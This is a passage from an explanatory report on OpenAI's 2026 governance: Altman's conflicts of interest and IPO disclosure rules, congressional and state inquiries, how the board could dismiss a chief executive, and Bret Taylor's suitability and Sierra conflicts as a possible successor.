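The Helion power agreements would almost certainly have to be disclosed because Altman owned about a third of the company, though it would be difficult to put a dollar value on a right to buy electricity from plants that have not been built. The disclosure rule exempts an insider's interest that comes only from a seat on the other company's board, a holding below 10% of its shares, or both. Altman's $3.2 million of Cerebras shares would therefore not require OpenAI to disclose its $10 billion contract with that company, and his position at Merge Labs might not require any disclosure either.

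Item 404 also does not cover proposals that a company has rejected or dropped. OpenAI turned down the $500 million investment in Helion, and the talks with Stoke ended without a deal, so the two episodes at the centre of the April report might never appear in a prospectus. OpenAI could still have to discuss them, or Altman's conflicts more generally, if its lawyers judged that investors would consider them an important risk.

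Under Item 402, which covers executive pay, OpenAI would have to publish the salary, bonus and share awards of its chief executive, finance chief and three other highest-paid executives, and explain how the board decided on them. Buyers would learn whether the directors had given Altman shares and what he had to do to earn them. They would not get a list of his hundreds of private investments, because disclosure rules cover his stake in another company only if OpenAI has dealt with that company.

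OpenAI's June filing was confidential, but *The Information*, a technology news site, obtained some of its contents. According to 新智元's summary of the site's report, related parties received 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 and provided $758 million of its revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence about Altman, since much of the spending went to investors, such as Microsoft, that also supply OpenAI with computing power.

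### Congress and the states

The congressional inquiry covered more than Altman's position at OpenAI. James Comer, a Republican, wrote in a letter of 8 May that the House Oversight Committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in startups artificially inflated the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives held stakes. He cited the Helion proposal as an example and said the findings would inform possible legislation on conflicts of interest and audits.

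He asked for a briefing from the OpenAI officer who oversaw the audit committee's work, and for all documents and communications about that committee. The request was not a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally required to meet his deadline of 22 May. No hearing, subpoena or report appears to have followed, and it is not public whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general, all Republicans, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They were also speaking for future shareholders, because state pension funds invest in index funds that track a whole market, and those index funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares once it joined the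 relevant index. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that the attorneys general called the pension funds likely "forced buyers". Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, who led the group, said he had "serious concerns about OpenAI's leadership".

The SEC declined to comment. 新智元 wrote in June that Altman's dealings had led to investigations by both the House and the SEC, but only the House inquiry is confirmed. Both letters came after the April report, and Comer cited it repeatedly, so they are evidence of the report's effect and cannot explain the doubts it described.

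### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April, ten days before the Journal's article, The New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a long investigation of Altman's honesty by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They described memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), that together formed "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). In one memo, Sutskever seemed concerned about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear".

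Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found rival companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman now. But they wrote the memos while they still worked at OpenAI, and some directors then on the board thought the memos confirmed what they already believed. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the presenter called the 2023 firing central to Farrow and Marantz's account of the problems with Altman's leadership. Much of their evidence therefore concerned events that OpenAI's investors had known about, at least in outline, when they invested more, though some investors may have learned the details for the first time.

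Doubts about a chief executive's candour matter legally in an IPO. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign the registration statement. If it contains a serious misstatement, buyers who lose money can sue every director and anyone else who signed it. In their defence, directors who relied on what management told them must show that they investigated reasonably. OpenAI's directors would be risking their own money and reputations on Altman's account of the business, and relying on him to report his outside interests in full.

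Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman in May by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo told him that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that."

### Management and the timing of a listing

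The Journal described Altman as having given up many managerial duties. Part of its evidence was that when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, went on medical leave in April, she named four executives to cover for her, and Altman was not one of them. OpenAI said he was concentrating on research, raising money and securing computing capacity.

Many founders hand over daily management as their companies grow, and securing money and computing power for OpenAI was enough work to occupy a chief executive full-time. But Altman's conflicts of interest were concentrated in that work. Helion sells energy, Cerebras sells chips, and SoftBank and Thrive provide capital. As he left more of the products to others, the share of his job from which he might have to recuse himself grew.

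Those products were also in trouble. OpenAI had rolled back Sora and told employees to cut side projects. In March, Simo told staff to treat Anthropic's growing success as a wake-up call and to concentrate on products for professionals and businesses. Altman's proposals for fusion and rockets did not fit that plan. A shareholder could read the cuts as a sign that Altman had spread the company too thin, or that OpenAI could correct its mistakes while he was in charge.

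Friar also reportedly disagreed with Altman about when OpenAI should go public. Business Today reported in April that OpenAI might not list in 2026 because Friar had flagged financial risks. By June, press accounts attributed her caution to missed targets for revenue and user growth, and to concern that OpenAI could not pay for all the computing power it had committed to buy. Friar had publicly denied that investors were unsupportive, but she could still have thought the company was not ready to list.

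Friar was apparently not alone. *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reports that executives had argued for months about whether the company was ready to go public, and that at one point in 2025 the target was late 2027 or early 2028. None of these accounts describes Friar questioning Altman's fitness for his job. But she would have to sign the registration statement and defend its figures beside him, and investors would notice if the two disagreed. Fortune reported that when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, he cited concerns about AI safety.

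Altman's "zero percent" remark on the Big Technology Podcast described his enthusiasm for running a public company. He did not say that he would refuse the job or leave before a listing. He was less negative about the listing itself, saying that "in some ways" he was excited for OpenAI to be a public company and in others "it'd be really annoying", as quoted by Rogelberg (2026). Still, the remark was unhelpful for a shareholder who already wondered whether he would put up with quarterly results and disclosure rules.

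## Who can replace OpenAI's chief executive

The board of OpenAI Group PBC chooses the chief executive, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses that board, so shareholders cannot vote to remove Altman or appoint Taylor. In April 2026 the company's board and the Foundation's board had almost the same members, so a shareholder who wanted Taylor had to persuade one small group that included both Taylor and Altman.

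### The Foundation's power over the board

The current rules came out of OpenAI's negotiations with California, which supervises charities that operate there, and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. Delaware represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Both states agreed not to object to the October 2025 restructuring in return for commitments about who would control the business.

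Under a memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI, dated the day before the restructuring, the Foundation holds a special class of shares called Class N. While it holds them, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers. The Foundation's control therefore does not depend on its ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company in late 2025.

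The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its stated mission, or create new shares that carry a vote in electing directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions. Without the approval requirement for new voting shares, the other shareholders could have tried to use their votes to gain a say in choosing the board.

OpenAI had been considering special voting rights for its nonprofit since at least February 2025. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) described them as a way to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such rights would also protect the board from shareholders who want a different chief executive.

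Nobody has comparable power over the Foundation. It was incorporated in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so no shareholders can vote its directors out, and the directors choose their own successors. A court can remove a charity's directors, and Musk asked one to remove Altman in his *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026). But a judge would need evidence that Altman had failed the charity, not just a shareholder's preference for another manager.

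### What shareholders can vote on

OpenAI accurately states on its website that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and "can replace directors at any time". It omits a distinction in California's memorandum, which describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), signed by critics of the restructuring including a former OpenAI employee, reports that the company's public certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

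This power would be very hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need the support of about 90% of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 74). Microsoft held about 27%, so the removal would fail if Microsoft also voted against it, even if every other shareholder voted in favour.

Those percentages have since changed. If OpenAI issued shares for the whole $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22%, and its opponents would need about 86% of the remaining shares. Outsiders can't calculate the exact figures because OpenAI has not published its current list of shareholders.

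The company's board had seven members in April. Even if the doubters had won such a vote, they could have removed only two directors in the first year, and would have needed a second vote in a later year to remove a majority. The Foundation would have filled each vacancy, so shareholders could not have installed a director who favoured Taylor.

### The vote to dismiss a chief executive

Dismissing a chief executive normally takes a simple majority of the board, but OpenAI appears to have raised that threshold in October 2025. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, whereas it previously required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarising an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. OpenAI has not published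 the bylaws, so the exact wording is uncertain.

The wording matters because the newsletter's figures are inconsistent. It states that Altman needs only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That is correct if the two-thirds threshold applies to all seven voting directors, including Altman. If it applies only to the six who are not employees, Altman has no vote and needs the support of three directors. The table shows what each version would have required in April 2026, assuming the threshold is a share of seats rather than votes cast.

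| Who counts towards the two-thirds | Who votes | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Directors who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nonemployee directors | All six | 4 | Any 3 |
| Six nonemployee directors | Five, without Taylor | 4 | Any 2 |
| All seven directors | All seven | 5 | Altman and any 2 |
| All seven directors | Five, without Altman and Taylor | 5 | Any 1 |

Taylor's recusal would thus make it easier for Altman to keep his job, because it would remove a possible vote for dismissal without reducing the number needed. Shareholders who promoted Taylor as the successor would have made Altman harder to remove.

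Shopifreaks adds that only about a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organisations see such rules as a way to entrench those in charge. The comparison is loose, because these rules usually govern shareholder votes, such as those on changing a charter. A rule that makes it harder for directors to dismiss the chief executive is more unusual. OpenAI's rule has a plausible defence, because four directors removed Altman in 2023 and almost destroyed the company.

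### The route from Altman to Taylor

A fund that wanted Taylor as chief executive would normally call the chair of the board first, but Taylor was the chair and was responsible for leading the oversight of Altman. He would be campaigning for Altman's job if he encouraged the idea, and if he dismissed it, he would be making the other directors' decision for them despite his personal interest in it. The proper course was to pass the matter to an independent director and take no further part.

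Directors of a Delaware corporation must put its interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care). Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to the same standards, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Altman could hardly judge impartially whether to dismiss himself. Taylor also has a personal interest, though a less obvious one, because his vote could create a vacancy that he would then fill, with whatever pay and shares came with it. Delaware law does not automatically cancel a decision in which an interested director took part, but that director's participation would greatly strengthen any court challenge to it.

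That would have left five people to decide: D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone and Ogunlesi. Kolter could attend as an observer but not vote. One of the five would have had to do the chair's usual job of deciding when the board meets and what it discusses. In 2023 the directors did not tell Greg Brockman, then the chair, about the meeting at which they fired Altman, which Fortune (2023) called unusual. Five directors trying to follow the duty of care, and to avoid WilmerHale's criticisms of the old board, would have taken longer because they would have had to look into the complaints, hear Altman's answer and consider other candidates.

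They would also have had to decide what they could consider. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On commercial matters they may consider both. California's memorandum does not specify which rule applies to choosing a chief executive, who greatly influences both kinds of matter. A fund's argument that Taylor would get a better price in a listing would count only if the directors treated the decision as at least partly commercial. Schizer described a more demanding standard for a nonprofit's board, testifying that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important responsibilities and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

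Four of the five would then have had to vote to dismiss Altman, or all five on the stricter reading of the bylaw. Choosing Taylor would have been a separate decision, probably by simple majority, and he would have had to accept. Altman would have remained a director of both the company and the Foundation unless his contract obliged him to resign or the Foundation's board removed him.

Neither California nor Delaware would have had to approve a new chief executive. The California Attorney General is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a sale of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move of headquarters out of the state, but the list does not include a new chief executive. The Delaware Department of Justice secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which more naturally describes changes to the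 rules than a change of personnel.

If the vote on the company's board fell just short, with three of the five wanting Altman out and two opposed, the Foundation might still be able to force his dismissal. Kolter has a vote on the Foundation's board, though not on the company's. If he joined the three, and Altman and Taylor again stood aside, the Foundation's board would favour dismissal by four to two. It could then replace the two dissenters on the company's board with people who would vote Altman out. This assumes that the Foundation decides such matters by a simple majority of those voting, but its voting rule is not public. Replacing two colleagues this way in the months before a listing would also be extremely hostile.

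Altman could also have agreed to resign, which requires no supermajority. Directors who had lost confidence in him would almost certainly have sought his resignation first, perhaps by offering him a role as chair or head of research. For a shareholder who wanted Taylor, securing four votes mattered less than finding a few directors willing to tell Altman that he might lose a vote.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

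If the company's directors had rejected a shareholder's complaint about Altman, an appeal to the Foundation would have gone to the same people plus Kolter, even though the Foundation appears to supervise the company's board, which in turn supervises Altman. Taylor chairs both boards, as *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) confirmed in July.

Not For Private Gain argued that the overlap between the two boards could make the Foundation's control "effectively meaningless". On the Foundation's board, the directors owe loyalty to the mission alone, but on the company's board they must also consider shareholders on most matters. If they came to think of themselves mainly as company directors, they would have little reason to use the Foundation's powers against the company. Those powers would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

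The same critics objected to how OpenAI defines an independent director. California requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who qualifies, and Not For Private Gain wrote that some directors had ties to OpenAI through other organisations. That May, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) had already argued that a future nonprofit board could in theory fire OpenAI's leaders again, but that Altman had made this "extremely unlikely" by bringing the board much more tightly under his control.

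OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. Two boards with different members could deadlock over a chief executive, and a public dispute between owner and directors would be hard on a company that needs as much capital as OpenAI does. The states also added some protections. Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit, pay and nominations committees, so Altman cannot help set his own pay. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI also had a year to move a second Foundation director off the company's board.

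Even the critics thought the result was much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control of the business. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed their statement, discussed the outcome on 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI*, which credits the two attorneys general with keeping the nonprofit board "very much alive and kicking".

The claim that Altman controls the board is harder to support. Every director but D'Angelo joined after Altman's return, and D'Angelo had voted to fire him. None of the others is known to owe Altman a job or a fortune. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors swayed by profits might protect Altman while he was raising money at ever higher valuations, but they would also be the most receptive to a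 shareholder who argued that Taylor would make the listing more valuable. Olson wrote in late April that the new directors were putting OpenAI under more pressure to deliver returns to investors.

### Leverage without votes

Investors have changed OpenAI before without a seat on its board. Microsoft committed billions of dollars and never got one. According to The Fletcher School, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. A year later it had done so. A new investor could in principle demand a change of leadership in the same way, but only before handing over the money. The shareholders who reportedly doubted Altman had already paid for their shares. OpenAI also had little need to give in to investors' demands because it had just raised more than it sought.

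An investor who doubts Altman could also sell their shares. Selling would end that investor's influence, and private companies usually restrict who may buy, but a run of sales at falling prices would worry employees who are paid largely in shares. Investors' reluctance would matter most during the listing, though in April nobody had asked large funds to place orders. If several of those funds told the banks that they would order fewer shares or pay less because of Altman, the directors could estimate how much he was costing the company.

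Employees showed in 2023 that they could overrule the board by threatening to leave. Mira Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Staff still had considerable power in 2026. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used Slack messages to report on an internal dispute that October.

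It is less certain that employees would use that power for Altman again. In 2023 Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and the board had not explained itself. A planned handover to Taylor, whom they had known as chair for more than two years, would be a much smaller shock. Many also had fortunes that depended on a successful listing. But no director could be sure how they would react, and that risk favours keeping Altman.

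Speaking to the Journal anonymously required no votes or money from shareholders, and it prompted the chair to make a public statement. It probably also made a quick change of chief executive less likely, since directors who replaced Altman soon after the article would have appeared to be taking orders from unnamed critics.

### Who decides on model releases

The choice of chief executive also affects which AI models OpenAI releases. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

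The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive's decision. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. California's memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) goes further, describing the committee as having the final say on new models.

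The committee would keep that power if Taylor replaced Altman. Its chair, Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, so he answers only to the Foundation. He does attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee cannot dismiss a chief executive whose judgment it distrusts. It can only block releases one at a time or persuade the rest of the Foundation's board to act.

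How well this works depends on people and documents that outsiders cannot see. The Foundation's board defined the committee's powers in a September 2024 written decision that OpenAI has not released. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, also lets a body with a public mission choose most of its board. According to Stokel-Walker, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They can therefore outvote all the outside investors combined, who cannot elect any director without the founders' support.

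Buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic gives an investor almost no say over who runs the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the founders who together hold a majority of its votes. Altman held no shares directly, so he had no votes as a shareholder. His formal protection was the reported two-thirds rule, which the board could presumably change.

Anthropic also separates the people who choose directors from the directors themselves. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they could replace four directors without voting on their own seats. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors would be judging a board they sit on, and the Foundation owns a stake worth well over $100 billion. One weakness of Anthropic's arrangement is that the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University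 of Texas, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's published rules are clearer on this point.

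## Taylor as a candidate for chief executive

Taylor was an obvious candidate for a shareholder to suggest. He had helped run Salesforce, a large listed company, and as chair he already knew OpenAI's directors and finances. He had also made Elon Musk complete the $44 billion purchase of Twitter after Musk tried to abandon it. The main obstacle was Sierra, the AI company Taylor runs, which buys OpenAI's models and sells products that overlap with OpenAI's own. There is also no public sign that he wanted Altman's job.

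### From Google Maps to Salesforce

Taylor, born in 1980, joined Google in 2003 after studying computer science at Stanford. He led the team that built the forerunners of Google Maps, which he co-created. He left in 2007 and co-founded FriendFeed, a website that gathered people's posts from several social networks into one stream. Facebook bought it in August 2009 for an estimated $50 million, adopted its "Like" button, and made Taylor chief technology officer in 2010. He left in 2012 to co-found Quip, which let groups edit documents and spreadsheets together. Salesforce, whose software helps companies manage sales and customer service, bought Quip in 2016.

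Taylor rose quickly at Salesforce. He became chief product officer in 2017 and president and chief operating officer in December 2019, and he led the purchase of the workplace messaging service Slack, which closed in 2021. On 30 November 2021 he became co-chief executive alongside Marc Benioff, the company's founder. Exactly a year later, Salesforce announced that he was leaving. He left at the end of January 2023, after 14 months as co-chief executive, and Benioff became sole chief executive.

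Taylor was co-chief executive of Salesforce only briefly, which leaves a short record to judge. The company's share price fell by more than 40% in his first year, but most software shares fell steeply in 2022, and he shared the job with Benioff. The previous co-chief executive, Keith Block, lasted only about 18 months, so the job may have been difficult for anyone working beside the founder. Taylor did learn how to answer to public shareholders at a company about as big as OpenAI later became. Salesforce's revenue was about $26 billion in the year to January 2022, and OpenAI's was running at $24 billion a year in March 2026. But Salesforce funded itself, whereas OpenAI would need outside funding for years.

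Taylor had never led a company through an IPO, the task some shareholders reportedly doubted Altman could manage. FriendFeed and Quip were both sold to larger companies. Taylor worked at Google when it went public in 2004 and at Facebook when it did in 2012, but he ran neither, and Salesforce was already public when he arrived. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had more direct experience because she held the same post at the payments company Square when it went public in 2015.

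### Holding Musk to his offer

Taylor had joined Twitter's board in 2016. He became its chair the day before Salesforce promoted him, when Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey stepped down as chief executive and the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, took over. Taylor had therefore already taken part in replacing a founder with an insider.

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or $44 billion. Technology shares then fell, and in July Musk announced he was pulling out, accusing Twitter of misleading him about the number of fake accounts. Taylor said the same day that the board would go to court to enforce the agreement. Twitter sued in Delaware four days later. Instead of damages, it sought an order forcing Musk to complete the purchase, a remedy the merger agreement allowed.

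By then Twitter's shares had dropped below $33, so shareholders would get about two-thirds more from the deal than from selling on the market. Taylor, the chair, led the dealings with Musk, and Fortune (2025) contrasted the "soft-spoken" Taylor with him. In early October, two weeks before the trial, Musk offered to go ahead at the original price. He completed the purchase on 27 October, dissolved the board and dismissed Agrawal.

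An OpenAI investor could find a lot to like in this record. Taylor had kept his nerve against Musk, a hostile and very rich opponent, and had got shareholders the full price. Musk was still OpenAI's opponent in 2026, and Taylor had also dealt with a second Musk bid while chairing OpenAI's board. In May 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported Taylor's testimony that a consortium led by Musk's company xAI had made a formal offer to take over OpenAI. The board had rejected that offer in February 2025.

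The Twitter case is weaker evidence that Taylor could run OpenAI. Musk had signed a contract with few ways out, so Taylor had a strong legal position and mainly needed to avoid settling for less. The sale also handed the company to a buyer who then cut most of its staff. It was a good result for Twitter's shareholders, to whom the directors owed their duty, but OpenAI's directors also have a mission to consider.

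Taylor did not enjoy the experience, saying in March 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that the public spotlight was new to him and that "I realized I didn't love that very much". He said he disliked the conflict whatever its outcome, and described himself as a builder who likes making things that people use. His remarks would not reassure a shareholder put off by Altman's "zero percent" enthusiasm for running a public company, since the job brings public attention.

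### Sierra as customer, partner and competitor

Taylor founded Sierra in early 2023 with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive he had known for nearly two decades. Sierra sells AI agents, programs that can talk with a company's customers and carry out tasks for them, such as processing an insurance claim. It launched publicly in February 2024, three months after Taylor became OpenAI's chair, with $110 million from the venture firms Sequoia and Benchmark.

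Sierra has since grown very fast. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), published on 23 November, Taylor and Bavor announced that they were raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Sierra had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts. Its valuation had almost doubled since May, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

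Leaving Sierra would be expensive for Taylor. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that he owned about a quarter of the company, which was then worth $10 billion, making his stake worth about $2.5 billion. If later funding rounds had reduced his share to 20%, it would have been worth $6 billion a year later. Investors were paying about 75 times Sierra's annual revenue, a price based on expectations of years of rapid growth, and they might well pay less if its chief executive left.

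Taylor told Robison in February 2024 that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI "in addition to a number of others." Sierra still combines models from different suppliers, and it tells clients this gives them the best technology without having to choose a model themselves. OpenAI wants those clients to use its own models, so it loses business each time Sierra picks a rival's.

The two companies also work together. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for companies to build and manage AI agents. VentureBeat listed Sierra and Decagon, one of Sierra's closest competitors, among the firms helping OpenAI design products for the platform. If OpenAI gave Decagon better terms or earlier access to a model, Sierra could lose customers.

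Frontier also made OpenAI more of a competitor to Sierra. Fortune (2026) called its launch OpenAI's "most aggressive move into the corporate world yet". Fisher (2026) writes in *OpenAI Frontier Promises AI Coworkers. Can Your Enterprise Deliver?* that one purpose was to help businesses use AI in customer-facing roles, which is Sierra's market. OpenAI has described Frontier as "the underlying intelligence layer governing all of a company's agents". A company could run Sierra's agents on such a platform, but it could also build its own agents and stop paying Sierra.

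In 2024, Taylor denied that Sierra competed directly with OpenAI's projects. He told Robison that Sierra operated "at a slightly higher altitude" because it made a product for businesses and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. That distinction was reasonable when OpenAI mostly sold a chatbot and access to its models, but it was much less convincing two years later.

Collison asked him in March 2026 whether Sierra was in effect a bet against artificial general intelligence, since better models might do its work unaided. "The short answer is I don't know," Taylor replied. He argued that most companies want a solution to a particular problem rather than a model, and that Sierra sells to different people inside a company than the model makers do. He also said there would still be "trillions of dollars of economic value" to come from existing models even if developers paused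 work on new ones. He was not proposing a pause, but OpenAI's next chief executive would have to persuade investors to fund the enormous computing costs of future models, and sceptical investors could cite that remark against him.

### The promise to step aside

When Sierra launched, Taylor promised to recuse himself from OpenAI's decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had gone further in 2023, giving up his seat on OpenAI's board to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI companies he was involved in.

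Taylor's promise is workable for a part-time chair. He can leave the room when directors discuss Frontier's pricing or a contract with Decagon, and another director can take over. OpenAI has not published how often he has done so. Frontier must have made the promise harder to keep, because selling agents to businesses became central to OpenAI's strategy, which the board is supposed to oversee.

Taylor could not keep the same promise as chief executive. He would have to set priorities for OpenAI's business products, decide which companies get early access to models, and settle disputes between the people selling Frontier and the people supplying Sierra. If he recused himself from those decisions, somebody else would be running much of the company. Shareholders who objected to Altman's investments would have a new chief executive whose fortune also depended on a company that does business with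 OpenAI.

Taylor could have resigned from Sierra and left Bavor in charge, but he would still have owned his shares. Selling billions of dollars of stock in a private company takes time and willing buyers. A blind trust, in which an independent manager controls the investments, would not have helped much as long as Taylor knew it held Sierra shares. OpenAI could instead have bought Sierra, but the directors would have had to negotiate a price of $10 billion or more with their incoming chief executive. That would have been a larger related-party transaction than any of Altman's that the Journal described.

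Taylor's stake in Sierra matters even if he stays as chair, because the disclosure rules for a prospectus also cover directors. His share is well above the 10% limit for exemption, so OpenAI would probably have to disclose Sierra's purchases from it if it listed. The bank BNY is also a Sierra customer, and its chief executive, Robin Vince, joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, as Dina reported. At least one director who might have to assess Taylor therefore runs a company that buys from Sierra, though the contract is presumably minor for a bank of BNY's size.

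Sequoia and Tiger Global have backed both Sierra and OpenAI, and would have known Taylor's work as a chief executive at first hand. They would also have had good reason to keep him at Sierra, because his leaving would have lost them on that investment what they hoped to gain on OpenAI. Nothing links either firm to the shareholders who floated his name.

### What Taylor has said about the job

Taylor is not known to have said publicly that he wants to be OpenAI's chief executive, or that he would refuse the job. He did not address the question in his April 2026 statement backing Altman. Most of his remarks on related subjects suggest reluctance.

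*Stop focusing on the AI drama* (Jones, 2024) reported that Taylor had called even the chair's post temporary and said in March 2024 that he spent most of his time on Sierra. Two years later he still said on Cheeky Pint that he had agreed "to temporarily be the chairman". Fortune (2025) reported that he preferred to think of himself as a computer programmer despite his success as an executive. His career fits that description, since he left Google, Facebook and Salesforce in turn and started a company soon after each departure.

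But he had accepted that post even though he was busy preparing to launch Sierra. He told Collison that, as he understood it, both the old board and Altman had agreed on him as a mediator. He also said it was impossible to leave OpenAI's board meetings uninspired. Taylor accepted a temporary post in an emergency and is still in it more than two years later, so he might do something similar again. If he replaced Altman, an interim appointment after a sudden departure seems more likely than a planned succession. An interim chief executive would struggle to sell shares to the public, though, because buyers would want to know who came next.

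### How he compared with Altman

Altman's clearest advantage over Taylor was in raising money. OpenAI's $122 billion round was about 70 times what Taylor and Bavor set out to raise for Sierra in November. Investors backed both companies partly because of the wider AI boom, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two men. But Altman had found backers for computing projects larger than any software company had needed, and there is no evidence that Taylor could do the same.

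Altman was also closer to the research. He is not a scientist, but he had spent years deciding which OpenAI projects to support and how much computing power to give its researchers. Taylor told Collison that he had "never been affiliated with a true research lab before" he joined the board. As chief executive, he would have had to rely heavily on the chief scientist and others to judge which expensive experiments were worthwhile. Staff loyalty also favoured Altman, at least in 2023. Taylor had been acceptable to both sides then, which might have softened the reaction to him, but nobody had tested whether staff would follow him.

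Taylor was stronger in selling to businesses, where OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic. He had sold software to large companies for years at Salesforce, and by November Sierra's customers included JPMorganChase, HSBC and Wells Fargo. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* reported that OpenAI was also considering new sources of income to support its valuation, including advertising in ChatGPT. Taylor had held senior technical jobs at Facebook, which makes most of its money from advertising.

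None of that required making Taylor chief executive. OpenAI could have hired someone with similar experience to work under Altman, and it already had Simo, another former Facebook executive, although she was on medical leave. Some observers expected a different change at the top. In early April, Peers, in *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera*, doubted that Altman and Friar could credibly pitch an IPO together, but thought Friar was more likely to leave. Altman had reportedly kept her out of some important meetings and had her report to one of his subordinates. Replacing Friar would have removed an embarrassing disagreement from the investor meetings, but it would not have addressed Altman's investments, and OpenAI would have lost an executive who had been through a listing.

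### What happened when Uber replaced its founder

The ride-hailing company Uber replaced its chief executive before going public, which gives some idea of what a board can gain and risk by doing so. In June 2017, after months of scandal over sexual harassment at the company and a lawsuit accusing it of using stolen trade secrets, five large investors demanded that its co-founder Travis Kalanick resign immediately, and he agreed the same day. Benchmark, later one of Sierra's first backers, led the investors.

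Uber had no successor ready. A committee of 14 executives ran the company for more than two months, and over a thousand employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return. He kept his board seat and a large shareholding. In August Benchmark sued him, alleging that he had deceived the board to gain control of extra seats, and in September he appointed two directors without warning the other directors. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought a large stake, most of it from existing shareholders, at a price that valued Uber at $48 billion, about 30% less than before the crisis.

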